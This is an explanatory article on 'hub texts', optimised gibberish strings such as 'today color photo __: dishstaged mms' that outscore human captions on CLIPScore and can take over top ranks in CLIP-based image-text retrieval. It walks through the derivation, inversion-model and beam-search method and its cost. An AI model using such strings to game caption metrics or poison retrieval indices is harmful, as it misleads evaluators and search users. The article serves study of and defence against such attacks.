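# Single Texts That Score Highly Against Many Images in CLIP-Type Encoders

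## What does it mean for one text to match many images?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network converts an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. When the two lists point in a similar direction, programs built on CLIP treat the text as a description of the image. Many later models use the same design and are called "CLIP-type encoders".

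In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) searched for a single text that would match as many images as possible. For the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, they found a nonsensical string of 23 tokens (words or pieces of words) that begins "today color photo __: dishstaged mms". For one test photograph, the human caption, "A couple of young boys with skateboards pass a city bus", scores 0.793 on CLIPScore, a measure of caption quality built on CLIP, while the string scores 1.012. The same string also outscores the human captions for photographs of a cat beside a laptop (0.981 against 0.780) and a small kitchen (1.034 against 0.806).

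A hub text is a single fixed text whose embedding lies unusually close to those of many images it does not describe. Deguchi and colleagues use the term in work published at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

### How CLIP compares an image with a text

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with a text. CLIP turns each image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the ViT-B/32 model, every embedding has 512 numbers, so images and texts share one 512-dimensional space, and a program can measure how close any text is to any image.

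The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of two vectors, not their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the cosine for all N × N combinations. Only N of these are real pairs. The step adjusts both networks so as to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which means that every step set about 33,000 real pairs against more than a billion false ones. If s(i, j) is the similarity of image i and text j, the loss for image i is

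−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where τ is a learned number, the temperature, that controls how sharply differences in similarity count. A second term does the same for each text across all the images, and the training objective is the average of the two.

In this formula, the loss depends only on differences between similarities, so adding 0.2 to every s(i, j) leaves the fraction unchanged. Training therefore doesn't require a true pair to reach a cosine anywhere near 1, only to score higher than the other pairs in its batch. The competing texts in each batch are ones that somebody had put next to an image on the web. A string like the one above almost certainly never appeared among them, so no training step would have pushed that exact string away from the images it fails to describe.

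### CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a grade for captions. Older measures compare a candidate caption with captions that people have written for the same image. CLIPScore needs only the image and the candidate:

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the embedding of the caption and v is the embedding of the image. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine in their data, and most raw values fell between roughly 0 and 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1, which is easier to read. The maximum score is 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes, so a score above 1 is possible but unusual.

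Dividing a score by 2.5 recovers the cosine. For the skateboard photograph, the string's score of 1.012 becomes a cosine of 0.405, an angle of about 66 degrees, and the human caption's 0.793 becomes 0.317, or about 71.5 degrees. Both angles are closer to a right angle than to zero, and the string's is smaller by about five degrees. But ordinary captions mostly stay below a cosine of 0.4, so this difference is enough to put the string at the very top of the usual range.

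Hessel and colleagues fitted the factor 2.5 to ViT-B/32 and warned that other CLIP models may produce a different spread of cosines, so a score of 0.8 may mean different things in different models. The scores of a hub text and a human caption are comparable only when they come from the same model.

People use CLIPScore because it tracks human judgement fairly well on ordinary captions. On a set of 17,000 expert ratings of captions for Flickr photographs, its rank correlation with the experts was 51.2 (on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), against 44.9 for SPICE, an established measure that relies on human-written references. When Hessel and colleagues compared true captions with copies that had one noun swapped for a wrong one, CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. These tests used readable sentences, so they don't show how CLIPScore rates strings that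 nobody would write.

### Searching with the same similarity

Cosine similarity is also used to search across images and text. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which is to encode the query, compute its cosine similarity to every item in the index, and return the k most similar items. In image-to-text retrieval the query is an image and the index holds texts, and text-to-image retrieval is the reverse. A hub text planted by an attacker can therefore appear in the results only if the index holds texts.

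In this invented example, the query is the skateboard photograph, and the index contains many captions, five of them correct for it. The table gives the top five results before and after someone adds the hub text.

| Rank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | two boys skate past a bus (correct) | today color photo __: dishstaged mms … (wrong) |
| 2 | a man waits for a bus (wrong) | two boys skate past a bus (correct) |
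| 3 | kids on skateboards in the street (correct) | a man waits for a bus (wrong) |
| 4 | boys riding boards beside a bus (correct) | kids on skateboards in the street (correct) |
| 5 | a skateboarder jumps over a rail (wrong) | boys riding boards beside a bus (correct) |

*Precision at 1* is the share of queries whose first result is correct. This query counts as 1 before the insertion and 0 after it. *Recall at k* is the fraction of a query's correct items that appear among the first k results, averaged over queries. Recall at 5 is 3/5 in both columns because the insertion pushed only an incorrect text out of the first five. *Mean reciprocal rank* is the average over queries of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result. For this query, that value falls from 1 to 1/2. Deguchi and colleagues consider only the first ten results, so a query with no correct text among them contributes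 0. One inserted text can therefore reduce a query's precision at 1 from 1 to 0 without changing its recall at 5.

When every image has five correct captions, even a perfect search engine scores only 20% recall at 1, because a single result can be at most one of the five. Deguchi and colleagues report 10.1% recall at 1 for an unmodified ViT-B/32 on one benchmark, which is its 50.5% precision at 1 divided by five.

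That benchmark is MSCOCO, a collection of Flickr photographs of everyday objects in their surroundings. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, gathered five captions per image from crowd workers. *nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2018) introduced a second collection, built around nearly 400 kinds of object that MSCOCO captions rarely or never mention. The third, Flickr30k, pairs photographs of everyday activities, events and scenes with five captions each, according to the survey *From Show to Tell* (2021). Deguchi and colleagues tuned their strings on 5,000 MSCOCO images and tested them on 5,000 others, as well as 4,500 images from nocaps and 1,000 from Flickr30k. The nocaps images are the hardest test of whether a string carries over to new images, because they differ most from the tuning images.

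### Hubs that arise and hubs that someone makes

The word "hub" comes from the study of nearest neighbours. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) defines Nₖ(x) as the number of other points in a set that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Every point has exactly k nearest neighbours, so the average of Nₖ over the whole set is always k, however the counts are spread. A hub is a point whose count is far above k, and an antihub is a point whose count is at or near zero. Hubness is the tendency for a few points to have very high counts while a great many have low ones.

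Hubness, the tendency of a few points to be near neighbors of many others, generally grows with the number of dimensions. Radovanović and colleagues scattered 10,000 points uniformly at random and measured the skewness of N₅, the number of times a point appears among the five nearest neighbors of other points. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when there is a long tail of popular points. With straight-line distance, it was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. Normally distributed points compared by cosine did not develop the long tail, but most real data did. Across 50 real data sets, the number of dimensions and the skewness of N₁₀ had a rank correlation of 0.62.

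For a CLIP-type encoder, the natural version of the count runs across the two kinds of input: the number of image queries that have a given text in their top k, or the number of text queries that have a given image in theirs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeighborRetr*, made the second count for CLIP with k = 15. A small number of images appeared for very many captions, often unrelated ones, while many other images appeared for hardly any. The frequent images are natural hubs, which result from how the embeddings are distributed rather than from tampering.

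Natural hubs are a nuisance, but deliberately made hubs can match far more queries. Zhang and colleagues used 25,000 MSCOCO captions to search an index of 5,000 images. If every image got an equal share, each would come first for five captions. The most popular natural hub came first for 102. (*A Strong and Robust Baseline for Text-Image Matching* (2019) reports a corresponding figure of 51 on MSCOCO for a matching model from before CLIP.) Zhang and colleagues then changed an image's pixels slightly to move its embedding towards the average embedding of 100 sampled captions. A single image altered in this way came first for more than 21,000 of the 25,000 captions.

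That result is for images, whose pixels an attacker can change by tiny amounts. A text token can only be replaced or left alone, so we can infer little about what a string can achieve from a count of 21,000 for an image. The hub text of Deguchi and colleagues is deliberate in the sense that they needed an optimising search to find it. It differs from the altered image in that the search changed nothing in the encoder, and the string already had the same embedding before the search.

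### Three meanings of "universal"

The term "universal caption" for such a string could refer to any of three claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support the next.

A text might match many images in the sense that its average score over them is high. The search by Deguchi and colleagues maximises this average. But a string can have a higher average than the correct captions and still score below them on most of the images. Suppose a string scores 0.80 on each of ten images, while the correct captions score 0.82 on six of them and 0.60 on the other four. The string's average is 0.80, and the captions' average is 0.73.

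Matching many images might also mean that the string outscores the correct caption on most individual images. The win rate is the share of images on which this happens, and it is the relevant figure for anyone using CLIPScore to choose between two captions for the same picture.

The strictest reading requires the string to rank first in a search over a whole index. It must outscore all the correct captions for the image, as well as any of the thousands of captions for other images that happen to fit well. The three readings give quite different impressions for ViT-B/32 on MSCOCO. The string averages 0.842 against 0.759 for human captions and has a win rate of 78.6%, but adding it to the index lowers precision at 1 only from 50.5% to 44.2%.

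That drop of 6.3 points understates how often the string ranks first, because it reflects only images where a correct caption had ranked first. On the other 49.5% of images, a wrong caption already ranked first, and the string could replace it without affecting precision. The string therefore ranks first for between 6.3% and 55.8% of the images, and even the upper figure is well below the win rate.

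In other uses of CLIP too, bringing images and texts closer together on average does not always improve rankings. A ranking depends on the differences between candidates, which can get worse even as the average improves. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, studied image classification, where CLIP picks the class name most similar to an image. They shifted all image embeddings and all text embeddings towards each other in steps. Across ten data sets, the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding shrank at every step, but accuracy improved only up to a point and then fell as the answers concentrated on a few class names. They call these names prediction hubs and distinguish them from hubs in the nearest-neighbour sense.

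In all three readings, "universal" means across images, not across models. Deguchi and colleagues ran a separate search for each of ten CLIP-type encoders and got a different string each time. For the larger ViT-L/14 version of OpenAI's CLIP, they found "photo taken using dnskarchivesdgs unparalleled".

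## Which point in the embedding space is closest to all images?

Deguchi and colleagues want a text whose average similarity to a set of images is as high as possible. They start with an easier problem that doesn't involve text, which is to find the vector in the embedding space with the highest average cosine similarity to those images. This vector, the hub embedding, is exactly the average of the image embeddings after each is scaled to length 1.

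### Deriving the hub embedding

Take n images and divide each embedding by its own length, so that image i becomes a vector xᵢ of length 1. The average cosine of a candidate vector v with the images is

J(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ (v · xᵢ) / ‖v‖

The factor v/‖v‖ is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum:

J(v) = (v/‖v‖) · m, where m = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ

The n separate comparisons have become a single comparison with the mean, m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, and it reaches that product only when the vectors point the same way. Since v/‖v‖ has length 1,

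J(v) ≤ ‖m‖

with equality when v points along m. (If m happened to be zero, every vector would average zero and there would be no hub embedding.) The length of the mean is therefore a ceiling on the average cosine of any vector whatsoever, including the embedding of any text. For a vector that points elsewhere, the average is ‖m‖ times the cosine of its angle with m.

Some search systems compare vectors in other ways, and Deguchi and colleagues also solve two of those cases. Let m′ be the mean of the image embeddings at their original lengths. With the inner product, the average score is v · m′. The best direction is that of m′, but no single vector is best, because doubling the length of v doubles its score. This may partly explain a result on text search. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) tested nine text encoders by planting optimised passages in text collections, and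 the encoders that use the inner product were more vulnerable than those that use cosine.

Under squared Euclidean distance, the point closest to all images on average is m′, the mean of their unscaled embeddings. If yᵢ is the unscaled embedding of image i, the average of ‖v − yᵢ‖² is ‖v‖² − 2v · m′ plus a constant. The gradient, 2v − 2m′, is zero at v = m′, so v must match the mean in length as well as direction. When all vectors have length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(v, xᵢ), so ranking by distance gives the same order as ranking by cosine.

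### How high can the average go?

The squared length of the mean is

‖m‖² = m · m = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ · xⱼ

Each xᵢ · xⱼ is the cosine between two images, so ‖m‖² is the average cosine over all pairs of images. The sum includes each image paired with itself, but with thousands of images those pairs hardly affect the average. The ceiling is the square root of that average, so it is higher when the images crowd together in one part of the space, and there is almost no room for a hub when they spread evenly around the origin.

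For a case simple enough to work out by hand, suppose every image has the form

xᵢ = a·c + b·uᵢ, with a² + b² = 1

Here c is a direction that all the images share. Each uᵢ is a direction that belongs to one image, at right angles to c and to all the other uᵢ, and all these direction vectors have length 1. Any two images then have a cosine of a². Averaging keeps the shared part at full strength, while the individual parts mostly cancel: together they contribute only b²/n to the squared length of the mean. The ceiling is √(a² + b²/n), which for 100 images gives these values:

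| a | Cosine between any two images | Ceiling on the average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.315 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.507 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.704 |

With a = 0.5, any two images are about 75 degrees apart, yet one vector has a cosine of 0.507 with each of the 100 images. In CLIP ViT-B/32, human captions average 0.759 on CLIPScore for MSCOCO images, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.304 between a caption and the image it describes. Since 0.304 squared is 0.092, a single vector could match the human average once the average cosine between images reached 0.092.

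CLIP image embeddings sit close together. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an average cosine of 0.47 between all pairs of 5,000 MSCOCO images, using a CLIP image encoder. The highest average cosine any single vector can have with these images is therefore √0.47, or about 0.686. A vector that reached this limit would average about 1.7 on CLIPScore, more than twice the figure for human-written captions.

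A second measurement gives almost the same ceiling. If v is itself one of the images, the formula for J(v) makes that image's average cosine with the whole set equal to ‖m‖ times its cosine with the mean. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, compared these two quantities for MSCOCO images in ViT-B/32 and found a nearly perfect straight line. Its slope was 1.461, which implies a mean of length 1/1.461, or 0.684. (Their main text prints the relation the wrong way round, as their appendix notes.)

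The highest average cosine that one vector can have with a set of images depends on the images as well as the encoder. One vector can be closer to a set of birds than to a mixture of kitchens, buses and cats. In *IsoCLIP* (2026), the distribution of CLIP cosines between non-matching bird photographs peaks at around 0.6. If the average is close to that peak, the ceiling for those photographs is about 0.77.

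Figures from Zhang and colleagues roughly agree with the square-root rule, though they are for text queries in ImageBind, an encoder for six kinds of input. The average cosine between the texts was 0.219, so the ceiling under the rule is 0.468. The centre of the text queries had an average cosine of 0.454 with them.

### What CLIPScore's clipping changes

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and replaces negative values with 0. The multiplication doesn't change which vector scores best, but replacing negative values can.

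Suppose two images point in exactly the same direction and a third points 150 degrees away from them. Without clipping, the highest average cosine is 0.41, from a vector turned 24 degrees from the pair towards the third image. Its cosine with the third image is still −0.59. Clipping raises that to 0, so the turn no longer increases the average. A vector pointing straight along the pair now averages 0.67, while the turned vector averages only 0.61.

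Deguchi and colleagues argue that their solution still holds when negative cosines are clipped to zero, because it has a positive cosine with every image. Clipping therefore doesn't change its score, and no other vector with a positive cosine to every image can score higher. A vector could score higher only by scoring zero on some images and much higher on the rest. Checking every way of dividing the images into these two groups is infeasible, since by their formula 5,000 images in 512 dimensions give a number of cases with more than 700 digits. They add that a vector scoring zero on some of the images would not be a hub.

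That last remark is about what should count as a hub, and it doesn't prove that the mean has the highest clipped average. But a proof is available if every pair of images has a positive cosine. Suppose a rival v has a positive cosine only with the images in some subset S. Its clipped average is then

(1/n) (v/‖v‖) · Σ xᵢ ≤ (1/n) ‖Σ xᵢ‖, with both sums over S

The squared length of the sum on the right is the total of all pairwise cosines within S. Adding another image to S adds only positive terms, so the sum is longest when S contains every image. The bound then equals ‖m‖, which the hub embedding reaches.

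The condition looks realistic, since the lowest cosine similarity between any two of the 5,000 MSCOCO images that Liang and colleagues compared was 0.05. Deguchi and colleagues may have tuned on a different 5,000 images, so this isn't quite a proof for their case, but it makes a better clipped solution unlikely.

### No text has to lie at the best point

The derivation covers every vector in the space, but an encoder produces only some of them. Levi and Gilboa studied CLIP embeddings before scaling and found that the image embeddings form a thin shell around their mean, with none near the mean itself. The text embeddings form a separate shell.

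An ordinary caption makes a poor hub. In the data of Liang and colleagues, the average cosine between two captions was 0.51, and the mean image and the mean caption were 0.82 apart. Together with the average cosine of 0.47 between two images, these figures imply that a caption paired with a random image has an average cosine of about 0.15. The hub text for ViT-B/32 does much better, with a CLIPScore of 0.842, or a cosine of 0.337. This is still only about half of the 0.686 ceiling. The ratio of 0.337 to 0.686 is the cosine between the hub text and the hub embedding, so the angle between them is roughly 60 degrees.

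So the string that outscores most human captions is still far from the best vector. Perhaps no string comes much closer, or perhaps the search, which first has to turn the vector into text, missed better ones. We can't tell which from the derivation. Images can come closer to their target, at least in ImageBind, where an image altered by Zhang and colleagues had an average similarity of 0.392 with the text queries, compared with 0.454 for the queries' own centre.

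### The highest average may not win most often

The size of a win over a human caption makes no difference to the win rate, but it does affect the average.

Suppose that three images point along one axis and two along another at right angles to it, and that each image has a caption with a cosine of 0.9. The mean of the five image vectors is (0.6, 0.4), and its length, 0.72, is the average cosine between the images and a vector in that direction. This is the highest average possible, but the vector's cosine is 0.83 with the first three images and 0.55 with the other two, so it scores below the caption on every image and has a win rate of 0%. A vector along the first axis averages only 0.60, but it has a cosine of 1 with the first three images, so it scores above their captions and has a win rate of 60%.

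The mean does badly here because the images form two groups and the mean falls between them. A central position is also less effective for vectors that an attacker inserts directly into a database. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), vectors near the overall centre made up about 30% of top-ten results, compared with about 80% for vectors near the centres of separate clusters.

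Even within one group, the mean is closer to some images than to others. Levi and Gilboa found that the MSCOCO images nearest the mean tend to show common scenes that could be almost anywhere, while those farthest from it often show distinctive people or objects. A text can therefore have a high average score but score poorly on unusual images.

One reason to maximise the average score is that it is easier than maximising the number of wins. The number of wins jumps whenever a score crosses a caption's score, and an attacker who wants to rank first in a search index may not know what else is in the index. Ben-Tov and Sharif define their goal as appearing among the top k results for as many queries as possible, but they maximise similarity to the average query instead, which needs only a sample of queries. In their tests on text search, passages with a higher average similarity appeared in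 the top results more often.

The average score is also a fairly good substitute for the win rate when a single string is compared with human captions. Deguchi and colleagues report both measures for 40 such comparisons, covering ten encoders, two search methods and two image collections. In every comparison, the string beats the human captions on more than half of the images if and only if its average score is higher than theirs.

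## How is a matching string searched for?

No computer could find a hub text by embedding every possible text and keeping the one with the highest average similarity to the images, because there are too many texts to try. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, so there are 49,408²³, or about 10¹⁰⁸, possible strings of 23 tokens.

Deguchi (2026), in *260624_NLP-colloquium*, the slides of a June talk, describes the alternative as starting from the best vector and looking for a text to match it, instead of checking which vectors different texts produce. Deguchi and colleagues first compute the hub embedding from their 5,000 tuning images, taken from the MSCOCO validation set. They then use a text generator to convert that vector into a rough first string, and improve it by replacing tokens one at a time.

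### From a vector to a first string

A text encoder is a nonlinear network, so there is no exact formula for turning an embedding back into text. Deguchi also points out that the hub embedding may not correspond to any text.

Deguchi and colleagues therefore trained an inversion model, a text generator that learns to reconstruct a text from its embedding. They started from mT5-base, a multilingual language model from Google, and used the captions in the MSCOCO training set as examples. The CLIP text encoder, which stayed unchanged throughout, turned each caption w into an embedding f(w). The inversion model received f(w) and had to produce w. Its training loss was

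−Σ log p(w | f(w))

where p(w | f(w)) is the probability that the inversion model gives to exactly the right caption. Training made 20 passes through the captions in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Every encoder has its own embedding space, so each of the ten encoders needed a separate inversion model.

The inversion model was trained only on caption embeddings, but the hub embedding is an average of image embeddings, which occupy a different part of the space. The model therefore has to extrapolate, and the embedding of the text it produces may be far from the target.

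Deguchi and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from the same hub embedding. They used epsilon sampling, which picks each next token at random according to its probability but excludes tokens whose probability is below a threshold, here 0.02. They embedded all 4,096 texts and kept the one with the highest average score on the tuning images, even if the inversion model gave another text a higher probability. Generating the candidates took less than a minute on one GPU.

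### Beam local search

Beam local search starts from the best of the 4,096 texts. It maintains a list of up to k strings, called the beam, and a record of which positions in each string are still untried. The procedure is as follows:

1. Put the starting string on the beam, compute its average score on the tuning images, and mark all its positions as untried.
2. For each string on the beam, choose one of its untried positions at random.
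3. Put every token in the vocabulary at that position in turn, leaving the rest of the string alone. Compute the average score of each resulting string, then mark the position as tried.
4. Pool the new strings with the old beam and keep the k strings with the highest scores.
5. If the beam has changed in any way, mark all positions in all its strings as untried again.
6. Go back to step 2, unless no string on the beam has an untried position left. In that case, stop and return the string with the highest score.

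The pool in step 4 includes the old beam, so the best score can never fall. Under the rule in step 5, the search for a 23-token string stops only after 23 consecutive rounds have left the beam unchanged. By then it has tried every possible single-token replacement in every string on the beam, and none scored high enough to join it.

A made-up example shows why it helps to keep more than one string. The vocabulary has four tokens, and each string is two tokens long. The rows of this table give the first token, the columns give the second, and the entries are average scores.

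| | a | dog | photo | mms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| **dog** | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| **photo** | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| **mms** | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Suppose k is 2 and the starting string is "a dog", which scores 0.20. In the first round, suppose the random choice is position 1. The search tries all four tokens there and keeps "photo dog" (0.26) and "mms dog" (0.25). In the second round, suppose the random choice is position 2 for both strings. No replacement improves "photo dog", but "mms dog" can become "mms photo", which scores 0.38. The beam is now "mms photo" and "photo dog". Two more rounds try the remaining replacements in both strings, none of which scores above 0.26, and the search returns "mms photo".

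With k = 1, the first round would have kept only "photo dog". Every single replacement makes that string worse, so the search would have ended there, at 0.26. It could still have been lucky with the order: if the first draw had been position 2, the search would have moved to "a photo" (0.23) and from there to "mms photo". (In a space of 16 strings it would of course be quicker to try them all.)

### From "a color photo" to the final string

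Deguchi and colleagues print six of the leading strings from their search on ViT-B/32, three from the beginning and three from the end. The first three are these, with the spaces inside "2010s" removed:

- a color photo detfrom the 2010s of kingfish's quash backpack'
- a color photo vc from the 2010s evident kingfish's quash backpack'
- a color photo vc from the 2010s evident kingiller's quash backpack'

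Run-together words such as "detfrom" appear because many of CLIP's tokens are pieces of words with no space after them. The fragment "det" looks out of place in an otherwise caption-like phrase, so the search had probably replaced one token by this point.

The last three strings are longer to read, so the table divides each into four parts. Reading down a column gives the whole string.

| Part | Third from last | Second from last | Final |
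|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | today color photo __: dishstaged mms | (unchanged) | (unchanged) |
| 2 | bays ], croc xiii | middle ], croc air | middle ], croc ée |
| 3 | ✬ trot knogely bw 7 | ✬ trot maker gely bw 7 | ✬ trot maker gely bw 8 |
| 4 | boarded : garethapproached cision | (unchanged) | (unchanged) |

The words "color photo" from the opening phrase remained in the final string, but almost everything else that made the first string look like a caption disappeared. This is unsurprising, since the procedure doesn't reward grammar or meaning.

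The strings also show that some leaders came from lower-ranked strings on the beam. One round replaces only one token in any string, but the second string differs from the first in two places ("det" became "vc", and "of" became "evident"), so it can't have come directly from the first. Its parent must have been a lower-ranked string, most likely one that already had "vc" in that position. A search that kept only the leader would have discarded that parent. The same happened near the end, where the second-from-last string differs from its predecessor in three places and the final string differs from the second-from-last in two.

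### What the search costs

For ViT-B/32, the search replaced tokens 382 times in a string of 23 tokens. It took nearly three and a half hours (12,486 seconds) on eight Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada GPUs, or about 33 seconds per replacement. For each encoder, Deguchi and colleagues ran the search with beam sizes of 5, 10 and 20 and chose the result that scored best on the tuning images.

The number of strings tried is not reported, but it can be estimated. Each round tries 49,408 tokens for each string on the beam. If the 382 replacements correspond to 382 rounds, a beam of 5 tries about 94 million strings and a beam of 20 about 377 million. Even the larger number is only about one in 10⁹⁹ of all strings of that length.

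The search is easy to split between GPUs. A main process gives each GPU a share of the vocabulary to test at the chosen position. With eight GPUs, an equal share is 6,176 tokens. Each GPU sends back only its k best strings. This doesn't miss any of the k best strings overall, because a string that isn't among the k best on its own GPU can't be among the k best overall.

Deguchi and colleagues give the time complexity as O(kT|V||D|), where k is the beam size, T the number of rounds, |V| the vocabulary size and |D| the number of tuning images. They add that T grows roughly in proportion to the length of the string. Under this formula, doubling the number of images doubles the scoring work, because each candidate string must be compared with each image.

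### One comparison can replace 5,000

For plain cosine similarity, the factor |D| is avoidable, because a candidate's average cosine with the images is the dot product of its embedding, scaled to length 1, with the mean vector m. This follows from the formula for the hub embedding, but no one has measured the saving.

The mean doesn't depend on the candidate, so a program can compute it once, before the search begins. Scoring each candidate then takes a single dot product with m instead of 5,000 comparisons with separate images. The total computation is one pass through the images plus O(kT|V|) for the search, so using a million tuning images would be almost as fast as using 5,000.

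For the same reason, raising the average score and turning the text's embedding towards the hub embedding are the same search.

CLIPScore clips negative cosines to zero, so the shortcut is exact only if a candidate has no negative cosines with the tuning images. Good candidates usually seem to meet this condition. The final string for ViT-B/32 never scores below 0.40 on the MSCOCO test images, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.16. A searcher could still recompute the leading candidates' scores with the full formula to be safe.

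The shortcut probably wouldn't shorten the three and a half hours by much. Comparing one text with 5,000 images in 512 dimensions takes about 2.6 million multiplications. Running the text encoder on a 23-token string takes hundreds of millions, and the shortcut doesn't reduce that.

This shortcut is not available when the scoring function is itself a neural network. *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text* (Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai, 2025) searches for a string that scores highly on COMET, a measure of translation quality. COMET passes the embeddings of the candidate, the source sentence and a reference translation through a further network. No mean vector can replace the data, so each candidate must be evaluated separately on each of 2,074 sentence pairs.

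### Where the search can fall short

Deguchi and colleagues tried beam sizes of 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 and measured the final score on the tuning images. The score rose up to a size of 20 but was lower at 50 and 100, though still higher than at 1. Search time grew in proportion to beam size and became extremely long at 50 and above, so they used no more than 20 in their main experiments.

Widening the beam, so that more strings are kept, can make the result worse. The extra strings produce descendants that can displace a string the narrower search would have kept, one that looks weaker now but would have led to something better. The same thing happens in the more common use of beam search, finding good routes through a large set of possible states. *Rectangle Search* (2023) notes that widening the beam sometimes produces a worse solution there, and *Beam Search* (Lemons, Linares López and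 colleagues, 2022) presents a variant that guarantees this won't happen.

Beam local search is especially prone to crowding, because each string produces tens of thousands of near-identical variants in every round. After the first round, all the strings on the beam are identical except at one position. Chance could also explain part of the drop, since the search chooses positions at random. Repeating the search several times at each beam size would show how much the result varies.

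Whatever the beam size, the search guarantees only a local optimum. The final string for ViT-B/32 has 23 positions with 49,407 alternatives each, so the search has ruled out about 1.1 million strings that differ from it at one position. A better string could still exist two replacements away, if each replacement on its own lowered the score too far for the string to stay on the beam. For one of the ten encoders, LAION's ViT-g/14, the older greedy search found a better string than the beam search did, averaging 0.767 on the MSCOCO test images against 0.747.

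The string keeps the length of the best of the 4,096 decoded texts. The string for ViT-L/14 has five words, one of them a jumble, while the one for LAION's ViT-g/14 has about 30 words and fragments. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) print the ViT-g/14 string in *単一の hubテキストが CLIPを壊す*, a Japanese version of the work. There is no reason to think that these lengths are the best for their encoders.

Deguchi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that strings of variable length might score higher. They left out insertions and deletions because they expected the computation to grow exponentially and the search never to finish in a realistic time. The number of possible strings does grow exponentially, but a local search doesn't try them all. A 23-token string has about 1.1 million neighbours by replacement. Allowing one insertion adds about 1.2 million (24 places, 49,408 tokens), and allowing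 one deletion adds 23, so the neighbourhood of each string would roughly double. The search might need more rounds to settle, but the extra computation looks manageable. A simpler option would be to run the existing search from several starting texts of different lengths.

### What "black-box" means here

Deguchi and colleagues describe their method as black-box, meaning it uses only inputs and the embeddings they produce. The Japanese version defines the term as not using the model's parameters. The search never computes a gradient through the encoder, and training the inversion model changes only that model's parameters. They class their COMET method, which found the hub embedding by gradient descent through COMET's scoring network, as white-box.

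The search is black-box, but it requires far more access than a few queries to a system. The searcher must be able to embed any text, first to train the inversion model and then to test tens or hundreds of millions of strings. They also need a list of tokens to try and the embeddings of a set of images, or at least their mean.

The search is easy to run on the ten encoders in the study because anyone can download them and use them on their own machines. It would be much harder with an encoder available only through an online service. At 1,000 texts per second, processing the estimated 377 million strings for a beam of 20 would take more than four days, and a service might well notice or charge for that many requests. If the service returned only similarity scores and not embeddings, the searcher couldn't use the inversion model or the mean-vector shortcut. Scoring each string against 5,000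 images separately would then take almost two trillion comparisons, so the searcher would have to use far fewer images and candidate strings.

Deguchi concludes that a company can block the search by not releasing the encoder behind its service, since the search requires running the encoder on new texts. This doesn't protect a service built on a public CLIP model, because the attacker can search on a downloaded copy.

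### Is finding the best string NP-hard?

Deguchi and colleagues state that finding a hub text is NP-hard, because it depends on the scores of all possible texts. In their COMET work, they argued similarly that confirming a text as the best requires computation over an exponential or even infinite space. These arguments show that brute-force search is infeasible, but not that the problem is NP-hard.

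NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" answer can be checked quickly given the right evidence. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it quickly, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them. The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to show that a known NP-hard problem can be translated into it quickly.

A problem with a huge number of possible answers can still be easy to solve if its structure leads straight to the best one. In the first step of the hub text method, for example, there are infinitely many vectors to choose from, but taking an average finds the best one exactly.

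The best string can be easy to find even when there are too many strings to check. Suppose a very simple encoder gives each token a fixed vector and adds up the vectors of all the tokens in a text. If the score is the inner product with the mean image vector, each token adds a fixed amount to the score, regardless of the other tokens. The best 23-token string is then the single best token repeated 23 times. A program could find it by checking 49,408 tokens instead of all 10¹⁰⁸ strings.

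CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, a network in which the effect of each token depends on the others, and there are hardness proofs for transformers. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether a given transformer encoder accepts any input of at most n tokens. An encoder accepts an input if it outputs 1, but they note that their results also hold if the output only has to reach some threshold. Deciding whether any text of up to n tokens has an average score of at least c is a problem of the same form.

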